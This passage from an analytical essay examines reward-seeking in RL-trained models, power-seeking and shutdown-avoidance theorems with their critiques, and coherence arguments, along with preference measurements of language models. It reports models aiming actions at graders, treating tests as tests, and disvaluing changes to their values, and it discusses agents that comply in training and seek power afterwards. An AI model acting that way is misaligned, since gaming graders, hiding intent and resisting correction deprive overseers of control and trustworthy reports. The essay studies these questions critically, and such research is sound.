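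The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One negative result from a course project doesn't refute the o3 findings, but it counts against any claim that reinforcement learning makes every model a reward-seeker. A good conditional law should explain the difference. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied, but that explanation would be convincing only if the law had predicted the result from measurements of the training.

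The o3 results also don't test the prediction about variety. They compare versions from successive stages of one training run, and nobody varied the number of environments while holding the amount of training fixed.

### A modest science or another unifying framework

Equations of selection can look more informative than they are. The Price equation is an identity, so if researchers measure every term after training, the terms will add up to the observed change whether the trait spread or died out, and the fit doesn't rule out any outcome. The equation becomes useful for prediction when researchers measure the terms early and use them to forecast later changes. Beam's developers did something closer to this, and their forecasts could have been wrong.

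The prediction about variety can also be proved wrong, but only if its supporters measure how well reward-seeking carries over between environments, and how much it helps, before the main experiment. Otherwise, if more varied training made a model less reward-seeking, they could always say that reward-seeking must have carried over poorly. *Physics of RL* proposes taking measurements along these lines. Researchers would first build small models in which they control these quantities, then check whether reward-seeking spreads along the expected S-shaped curve and whether it needs less of a head start when there are more environments. After that, they would try to measure the same quantities in the training of leading models.

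This work already does better than catastrophe theory on two of the warning signs. The grader gap measures reward-seeking independently of how much reward the model earned, whereas Zeeman's only evidence for an attractor behind self-pity was the self-pity itself. Researchers have also tested some rival explanations. Beam's developers compared their method with predictions from prevalence alone, and Højmark and colleagues set other authorities against each other.

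The signs about assumptions and terms are harder to dismiss. Meinke is open about the simplified model's assumptions, but admitting that an assumption is unrealistic doesn't test it. "Reward-seeking" also has two meanings. In Meinke's essay it is a habit of reasoning about reward and acting on that reasoning, while Højmark and colleagues define it by how behaviour responds to beliefs about the grader, whether or not the model puts any of this into words. The two can differ in practice, so a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote out reasoning about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

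It is too early to say whether the theory has spread more widely than its results justify. Meinke hopes that alignment will become an exact science, in which a few large-scale quantities determine the outcome of training and most other details have little effect, as happens in parts of physics. Of the programme's ideas, this one most resembles the older frameworks, and there is still little evidence for it. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that measurements early in a training run can help predict how some traits will change.

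### Whether the laws would hold for much stronger systems

People who expect powerful optimizers to share properties worry that a strong enough system will stop behaving as it did in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a misaligned, power-seeking system would do what its supervisors want as long as it expected them to penalize anything else. Once it noticed training was over, it would seek power more directly. If so, researchers could predict its behaviour in training very accurately and still be badly wrong about what it does afterwards.

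Sceptics of universal claims share this doubt for a different reason. Beam's constant κη is specific to one training recipe, and developers change their data, methods and scale with each generation. If researchers have to refit the constants every time, they will be able to describe past training runs well but will have no law that applies to the next one.

The measurements may also get less reliable as models improve. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognize the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, a later model, GPT-5.5, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. A reader commenting on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the paper's method works only because models haven't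 yet learned to distrust documents in their training data. If models learn this, a shrinking grader gap could mean either that they care less about graders or that they have stopped believing the documents.

Breeders deal with part of this problem by remeasuring heritability as a population changes. Developers could similarly test each saved version of a model and forecast only the next stretch of training, which would help them decide whether to continue a run or change its rewards. Forecasts about systems several generations away, trained by untried methods, would need evidence that the same relationships still hold after such changes. Researchers could start collecting that evidence by publishing predictions for each new generation before its training begins.

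## Whether power-seeking theorems predict what trained systems do

If a theorem held for every capable agent, researchers would not have to refit their laws to each new generation of AI. The best-known attempt at such a theorem is the set of power-seeking theorems by Turner and colleagues, first released in 2019 and published in final form in 2021. Critics dispute the step from what is optimal for most reward functions to what a particular trained system will do.

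### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent could collect starting from s. E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. Without the fraction at the front, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. The fraction turns it into something like an average per step.

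Suppose the coffee robot is in Off, the reward there is 0.6 and γ is 0.9. The robot collects 0.6 at every step forever, which comes to 6 after discounting. Subtracting the first 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again. The power of Off is therefore its average reward. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, that average is 0.5, while the counter's power is 0.75. The dock's power is slightly lower than the counter's, about 0.749, because a trip to the counter can fail and waste a step.

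These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the average included only a reward function that gave 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, Off would have a power of 1, as much as any other state. To claim that Off usually has less power than the counter, Turner and colleagues need a definition of "usually" that doesn't depend on one choice of reward functions.

### What "most" counts

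The theorems define "most" by taking any set of rewards, shuffling it among the states in every possible way, and counting how many arrangements favour each side. "Most" means that, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many arrangements favour one side as favour the other. Ties don't count, so in the weakest case "most" can mean exactly half of the remaining arrangements.

The coffee robot's six reward arrangements show how the proof works. In two of them, Off is the best place to settle. Swapping Off's reward with the counter's or the dock's turns each of these two arrangements into one where staying on is best.

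| Rewards for Off, counter, dock | Best place | After swapping Off and counter | After swapping Off and dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Off | 2, 3, 1 (counter is best) | 1, 2, 3 (dock is best) |
| 3, 1, 2 | Off | 1, 3, 2 (counter is best) | 2, 1, 3 (dock is best) |

The swaps never produce the same arrangement twice, so at least two arrangements are against shutdown for each one in favour, which gives four out of six.

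The main theorems extend this to much larger environments. Turner and colleagues list the possible futures from each state, recording how often the agent would visit every other state. If swapping the names of some states turns one list into part of another, the state with the longer list has more power for most distributions of rewards. The companion theorem compares futures in the same way to show which of two actions is more often optimal. The version that works for every discount factor requires the two actions to lead to regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, a condition that few environments satisfy. Another version, for agents that maximize average reward over the long run, covers the coffee robot. Such agents tend not to end up in any one state where they could stay forever, and if they can't leave that state once they enter it, they have to avoid entering it.

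The theorems do not imply that an agent will collect power at every opportunity. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is still twice as likely to be optimal, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. Keeping options open can also be harmless or even welcome. The theorems suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer possible futures.

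### Counting sheep instead of switching off

Which option most reward functions favour depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose engineers replace the Off state with seven states in which the robot sits in a cupboard, counting something different in each. It can move freely among the seven but can never leave the cupboard. The robot now has nine places where it could settle, and seven of them are in the cupboard, so the highest reward falls there in seven ninths of all possible arrangements of rewards. Most reward functions now favour entering the cupboard, whereas before the change most favoured avoiding Off, even though the robot is no more useful in the cupboard than it was when switched off.

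Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls a region of this kind Dreamland and uses it to pose a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. If the seven flocks always share one reward, the share of arrangements that favour the cupboard drops back to a third. But then the number of states no longer determines which option most agents prefer, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number. Alternatively, they could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case telling an AI about Dreamland would be an easy way to make it safe.

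The second option would work only if real goals were spread evenly over all the arrangements, which isn't realistic, since a robot that had learned to care about coffee would have no interest in sheep. The first option is more plausible, but it requires people to know something about an agent's goals before they know which states to count separately. A robot that cares only about coffee may be indifferent among thousands of places without coffee, and those places give it no reason to stay on, however many there are. It would still have a reason to avoid Off, because it can't serve coffee there. That is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, which never involved counting. Dreamland is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that the theorems support the informal argument than to the informal argument itself.

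### Why a vote says little about one agent

Thorstad also objects to what he calls premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe needs the premise that AI will pursue power over people, but Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people couldn't switch off an AI that was already trying to take control, but it gives much less reason to expect an AI to try.

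Turner and colleagues' conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at others' expense would help to fill this gap. Thorstad considers the argument that this follows from the theorems because an agent with more resources has more options. One difficulty, which he credits to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, is that disempowering people could also close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Another is that "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that most wants to be off can gain power by shutting itself down.

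The permutations also have little to do with how any particular agent makes decisions, a problem that Thorstad calls "motivational inertness" in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The coffee robot acts on the rewards it has, and its calculation already includes any uncertainty about them, so it has no reason to consider other arrangements of rewards that it might have had. To illustrate the mistake of predicting behavior from permutations, Thorstad imagines a person deciding whether to help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. Of the 24 possible rankings of those acts, 18 put something other than helping first, but that is no reason to think a reasonably decent person is likely to harm her.

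Defenders can answer that they know much less about a future AI than about a decent person, and that the vote expresses their ignorance. This is a fair use of the theorems, but it assumes that no arrangement is likelier than another. Suppose developers' methods give a 90 per cent chance of producing one of the two arrangements in which Off is best. The robot then avoids shutdown only 10 per cent of the time, although avoiding it is still best in four of the six arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems don't address.

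### From useful power to catastrophic power

Of the three claims that Thorstad distinguishes, the theorems best support the weakest, that power would help with many goals. To show that agents will pursue power, one also needs to know what they would have to give up to get it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends a version of the power argument that doesn't rely on counting goals. If an agent treats its goal as settled, and people might override it before it finishes, then almost any goal gives it some reason to reduce the chance of being overridden. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of this effect without its magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction". Suppose the chance of an override is 10 per cent and the agent would lose half of what it could achieve if overridden. Preventing the override is then worth 5 per cent of what it could achieve, so the agent would resist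 only if it had to give up less than that to do so.

The same question of size arises in an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad also examines. Their model divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources among them to maximize total utility. Suppose nothing the agent did to one region could change that region's utility by more than 5. The agent would take the region's resources if it could use them to gain 8 elsewhere, but the theorem wouldn't imply that it takes anything if it could gain only 3. Thorstad finds the result plausible but unsurprising, and compares an agent that places no value on people to himself grinding coffee beans every morning. He replies that designers could give the region where people live a large weight.

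In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, an agent that gives the human region a large weight still rearranges it to suit its own preferences. Designers would therefore have to make the agent value the right things about people, not just value the region. The theorem can't show how hard that would be.

An agent with the wrong values need not want to disempower anyone. Thorstad points out that an agent that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad doubts that the usual examples of training gone wrong show errors of this size, since many come from very simple systems. For instance, one agent that was rewarded in training for opening chests with keys went on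 collecting keys and ignored the chests. As evidence that newer systems understand human values better, he reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model can recognize an unacceptable plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence of what an AI would do during a long task when nobody asks it to judge the plan.

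### Decision-makers that can change targets

Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem, which Krakovna and Kramar used, assumes only that a decision-maker is retargetable, not that its policy is optimal. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, which could be a reward function or almost anything else, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to outcome A corresponds to n different settings that lead to B, and no two settings for A share any of these, then at least n/(n + 1) of the settings that lead to A or B lead to B.

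Suppose a machine has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and switches itself off only when the dial is at 1. This machine is retargetable, and it stays on at five of the six settings even though it isn't maximizing anything. A machine that switches itself off at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli argue that useful AI will be more like the first machine, because developers want training methods that work for many different tasks.

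Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An older learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the reward. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and its reward depends on which items it is carrying at the end. There is a key in the first room and a sword further on. If the key is worth more than the sword, the agent may stay where it is, but if the two rewards are swapped, it goes to get the sword. The better algorithm is retargetable because it is more capable. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that current agents are safe because, like DQN, they are too limited, and can't carry out the complicated actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes.

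This is the most valuable idea in the 2022 paper because it links power-seeking to something researchers can observe. If it is right, agents should resist shutdown under a wider range of rewards as training methods improve, and experiments could test this.

The size of the effect still depends on what the rewards are assigned to. Far more of the game's possible screens lie outside the first room than inside it, partly because the score and the player's items can vary in more ways there. If every screen can have its own reward, the ratio in favour of leaving is therefore enormous. If rewards depend only on the items, which is more plausible in practice, swapping the key and sword shows only that at least as many arrangements of rewards lead the agent out of the room as keep it there.

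The conclusion can even reverse depending on what is retargeted. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder on its first move, and it has four other moves available. An agent whose settings redirect its choice of final outcome will tend to climb down, since most outcomes require it to be alive. An agent whose settings redirect only its choice of first move will tend to pick one of the other four and die. Turner and Tadepalli note that the second kind of retargeting seems less worrying but also less useful. Anyone applying their theorem to a language model would therefore have to find out what changing its training redirects.

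### Random desires and later choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses ordinary decision theory, without Markov decision processes, to ask which choices an agent called Sia would be more likely to make if her basic desires were random. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her present desires, and choices that give her more choices later.

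Simple cases show where two of these come from. Suppose an agent can have either of two outcomes for certain or toss a coin between two others, and how much it likes each of the four outcomes is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best option about 29 per cent of the time, less than the third it would be if all three options were equally likely to be best, because an average of two numbers is less likely to be very high than a single number is. The preference for actions that leave more choices for later can be stronger. If one action leads to three possible plans and another leads to only one, and all four plans are equally likely to be best, the first action is best three times in four.

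These biases can conflict, because an action that leaves more decisions for later may also make the outcome less predictable. Asked about a case like this, Gallow replied, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out". Gallow also finds no bias towards survival. Clark reports that Gallow thinks people shouldn't give better than even odds that Sia's choices will promote survival.

The bias towards preserving desires is also open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. Even if it does, we would need evidence that trained systems are rational in that way before predicting that they will resist changes to their goals.

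Gallow accepts that one could object to how the probabilities are spread over Sia's desires. That choice matters as much here as it does in Dreamland. Under real goals, similar situations usually have similar value. A robot that likes serving coffee in the kitchen on Monday will probably like it on Tuesday too, but random desires don't reflect this pattern.

### Tarsney's partial vindication

Tarsney aimed to find a more general version of the power claim that is true. In his framework, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random. No outcome is favoured in advance, no set of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

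If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also lets the agent improve on every lottery in the second, whatever the agent wants, it is almost certain to choose the first. Extra money or computing power might come close to meeting this stronger condition.

Gallow warned that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively with no downside, it is useful by definition, and the claim that it is useful is uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that these results are elementary but answers that they have consequences, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful situation will accept at least a small risk of something bad to get there.

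Survival counts as a form of power because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, while a surviving agent can do nothing or something else. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealization. It ignores the different effects that being off and doing nothing can have on other people. In the coffee robot example, the staff may buy a better robot if this one is off, but may not if it stands idle in a corner. A robot that wanted people to have coffee could therefore bring something about by being off that it couldn't bring about by doing nothing.

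The bigger limitation is that real choices usually involve giving something up, so neither situation offers everything that the other does. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with random utilities will tend to choose. The proof compares two situations. With four possible outcomes, they look like this:

| | Situation A: rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | Situation B: give one outcome a chance of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6 |
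|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-please agent (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard-to-please agent (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers A because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers B because it wants the best chance of the one good outcome. We therefore can't predict which option an agent will choose if we know only that it wants power.

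The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every agent would rank that above its other options, because it would get almost exactly what it wanted. Whether it would try for such power still depends on the risk. If success is worth about 1 to the agent and failure 0, an agent whose present prospects are worth 0.5 will try when its chance of success is above 50 per cent, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 will need a chance above 95 per cent.

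The argument is therefore strongest for a machine far ahead of everyone else. It is much weaker for a machine with many comparable rivals, because pursuing power is then risky and means giving up other things. Decision theory can't establish whether any machine will get that far ahead, because that depends on how AI develops.

### Turner's change of mind

Turner himself may have given the most severe verdict on the 2021 theorems, though he had defended them in an early online discussion with Richard Ngo. Ngo objected to studying optimal policies at all. He argued that the best possible policy for a human might include being born with enormous knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied that the theorems were a deliberately simple starting point, like a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, and that researchers could make them more realistic later. Ngo answered that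 some simplifications describe a different thing, just as a complete table of the best moves in a game isn't the same as skill at playing it.

Turner later agreed with Ngo's objection and called ignoring it a serious error that had made the work much less useful. Turner also came to think that the 2021 paper confuses reward with a trained system's goals, but considers the 2022 paper less confused on this point and more likely to apply to realistic systems. Turner found it unrealistic to assume that every rearrangement of a possible goal is also a possible goal.

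The proofs still hold, and Turner still finds them interesting as results about agents that plan using an internal utility function. But to apply them to a trained system, it is no longer enough to show that the system was trained with rewards. Researchers would have to find such a utility function inside it, or at least show that it behaves as if it had one.

### Unchecked assumptions and shifting terms

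Turner and colleagues stated their assumptions openly, so their theorems are a milder case of the first warning sign than Zeeman's models of dogs and governments. Later work has dealt with some of those assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli's results don't require optimal policies, and Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals that fit an agent's training. But nobody has shown that training treats the rearrangements of a goal even roughly alike. Researchers could test this on a small scale by shuffling the rewards in one environment many times, training an agent on each version, and comparing the share of agents that avoid shutdown with the minimum the theorems predict. A good match would support extending the theorems from optimal to learned policies, but it wouldn't show what happens when developers choose the rewards for a purpose, as they do in practice.

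The second sign, shifting terms, is easier to find. "Most" can start as a count of arrangements and later be used as a probability, and a reward function can later be treated as a trained agent's goal. Turner and colleagues correct the second shift in a footnote to a later version of their 2021 paper, which says that reward functions describe an agent's goals only some of the time, for instance in chess. Turner and Tadepalli also correct it in a footnote, where they admit to using the term loosely.

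The most troublesome word in the theorems is "power", which there means the ability to do well by many different goals. Turner and Tadepalli nevertheless conclude that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that "seek power over the world", a phrase that suggests power over others. Tarsney illustrates the difference with a group of friends ordering pizza, all willing to accept whatever any one of them suggests. Each friend has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's gain in power does tend to reduce another's, but showing this takes a further argument. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others. People who cite their theorems as proof that AI will try to control humans overlook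 that warning.

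## Whether capable agents must have consistent preferences

Tarsney's results about power, like many earlier arguments, assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. Yudkowsky and others have argued that capable AI will fit this description, because any other agent would sometimes throw away things it values. The argument draws on well-known theorems, but people disagree about whether those theorems support it.

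### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for it to count as an expected utility maximizer. The preferences are between lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. They have to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
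- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of the same third prize doesn't change which one the agent prefers. If it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water.
- Continuity: no prize is infinitely good or bad. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and keep Y when Z is likely enough.

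The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if its ranking of lotteries matches their ranking by the expected value of some utility function. The agent's preferences between gambles determine the utilities. We can set the utility of the coffee robot's best outcome, the counter, to 1 and that of its worst, Off, to 0. If the robot is indifferent between charging at the dock and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the counter and a 60 per cent chance of Off, the dock's utility is 0.4.

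The theorem places no limits on which outcomes the agent likes or how it makes decisions internally. It also doesn't imply that an agent will lose anything by violating an axiom. Showing that requires a separate argument, usually a money pump.

### Money pumps and Yudkowsky's inference

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap it likes. It starts with A and $10. A trader offers it C in exchange for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, then A for B plus $1. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with A again, but only $7. Two more rounds would leave it with $1.

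A similar argument, called the Dutch book argument, applies to beliefs. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't. The agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost 1.20 and pay 1 whatever the weather, so the agent is certain to lose 0.20.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky infers that a capable agent will look from the outside like an expected utility maximizer, because it won't keep accepting losses caused by inconsistent preferences. Tarsney is sceptical of the version of this argument that relies on selection, and refers readers to critiques by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

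### Thornley's agent with gaps

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reviews the theorems cited for this inference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses, and Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, if no alternative policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, the agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But that theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the error to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so treated an agent without circular preferences as if it must rank all its options.

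An agent that always chooses something can still have incomplete preferences, as an example from Thornley shows. Let A be a Fabergé egg, A-plus the same egg with a dollar added, and B a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A-plus to A but has no preference between B and either of them. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer any improved version of A to B, just as someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars would prefer whichever pot gained a dollar. Thornley calls the agent's attitude a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because B would need the same utility as both A and A-plus, while A-plus needs more than A.

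Suppose this agent has A-plus and knows that it can swap it for B, then swap B for A. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up with the egg but not the dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If it swaps A-plus for B, it then refuses A, because A is worse than A-plus. It ends up with either A-plus or B, and it doesn't prefer any other available option to what it has. Following this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

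The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its history. It may trade B for A in one case but refuse the same trade after giving up A-plus. A defender of expected utility could treat "A after giving up A-plus" as a separate outcome, but if outcomes can be defined that freely, any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all the other axioms in 2022, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that preferences are complete. Thornley argues that if completeness fails, those arguments lose their force as well.

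In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful but don't resist being switched off. An agent that was merely indifferent about when it shut down might resist for a tiny benefit, just as an extra dollar settles the choice between two equal pots of money. If the agent instead has a gap in its preferences between shutting down earlier and later, a small benefit need not lead it to resist.

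### Whether an agent would gain by filling its gaps

Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps can avoid sure losses and still miss gains. In their example, John and David share a pizza. They sometimes get the chance to exchange it for one with another topping, and either of them can veto the exchange. Their utilities are:

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
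|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. If they have mushroom and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. As a pair, they don't rank anchovy against either pepperoni or mushroom.

They could do better by signing a contract in advance, in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. Suppose this changes mushroom to anchovy 10 per cent of the time and anchovy to pepperoni another 10 per cent of the time. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom a tenth of the time, and each gains 0.1 in expected utility. If offers of pepperoni are twice as common as offers of anchovy, they can toss a coin to decide whether David's concession applies, to keep the exchange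 balanced. After the contract, the pair ranks every topping. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like these in their preferences have an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, until they maximize a utility function. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier and credits Soares with changing his mind.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. John and David ignore the future when they accept or refuse a pizza, but plan ahead when they sign the contract. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both find attractive. And if they could trade mushroom for sausage later, they might want mushroom now, so the argument would have to use values that change over time.

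The most important assumption in Wentworth and Lorell's argument is that a system with no preference between two options refuses to swap one for the other. Thornley's agent may swap in either direction, so it can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni without signing a contract. If it knows its options, its rule already prevents it from choosing a plan that it considers worse than another available plan. An agent might also lack a preference because it lacks information or computing power, and in that case it may not contain subagents like John and David who could bargain. The argument is therefore stronger for committees and markets, where the parties with vetoes exist, than for a single AI.

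The original claim that capable agents must have consistent preferences rested on an unchecked assumption. People cited theorems for a conclusion that requires complete preferences, but they hadn't shown that advanced AI would have them. The debate since then has been more useful because both sides can identify the assumptions on which they disagree. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves a small theorem of the disputed kind. It explicitly assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, and that the values in question concern only the state at some final time. Anyone applying the theorem to an AI can check whether those conditions hold.

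### How much pressure towards consistency

Bales's objections would still matter if the dispute about gaps were settled, because there is no sure-loss argument for continuity. The closest argument concerns an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, however small. That policy may be strange, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent avoids the risk in exchange for its penny.

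Even where a sure loss is possible, avoiding it may not be worth the effort. Suppose a company has three directors. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because hardly anyone is in a position to profit from such cycles. People who want to take advantage of a company or an AI can usually lie to it or exploit its ignorance instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against that.

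Consistency also has disadvantages. Calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world can take more computation than any machine could do. Developers who work on removing inconsistencies have less time for other improvements, such as making the system better at spotting fraud. And an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't design a consistent successor that keeps all three preferences. A successor that preferred A to C, for example, would pay to exchange C for A, which the original would consider worse than making no trade.

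Bales concludes that development will probably push AI towards approximating expected utility maximization, most strongly in situations it often encounters or where exploitation is a real risk. Grace (2021) had also argued for a force in one direction, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The claim that such a pressure exists is much easier to defend than the claim that every capable agent must have consistent preferences, and it leaves the strength of the pressure to be measured.

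### Measuring the preferences of language models

The most influential measurements come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, then fitted a model in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average:

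P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is the variance of that utility. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. If a model chose at random between the options in each pair, a quarter of triples would, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The value larger models placed on a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average value of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models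 named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the values were disturbing. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. But the results give mixed support to the argument about power. Larger models tended to give low scores to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and scores for non-coercive power didn't change with model size. Larger models did give lower scores than smaller ones to having their values changed.

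Mazeika and colleagues' treatment of uncertain answers matters for Thornley's objection. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A regardless of which outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Averaging over both orders turns either habit into an even split, which the researchers interpret as indifference because the fitted utilities predict choices much better after averaging. But a preferential gap could also produce an even split, and the fitted model can't represent gaps because it gives every outcome a number. More decisive models produce fewer even splits that could be gaps, but only a test that improves one of the options can distinguish a gap from indifference.

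### Retests in 2026

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran something close to that test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After discarding sets whose order was unclear, they had 100 left. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed on one set and one alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family were:

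| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. But their test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a model with a 5 per cent chance of one at each of the six steps would pass only about 74 per cent of the time. The test can also be too easy, because a model that always chose the same side would pass. A failure also doesn't show which kind of inconsistency is present. A model with a gap might choose arbitrarily between the album and either version of the egg, and by chance choose the better egg slightly less often.

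In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that the inconsistencies have a pattern. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill. One model, gpt-oss-20b, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. If a model follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third and C, A, B the rest, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A each two-thirds of the time.

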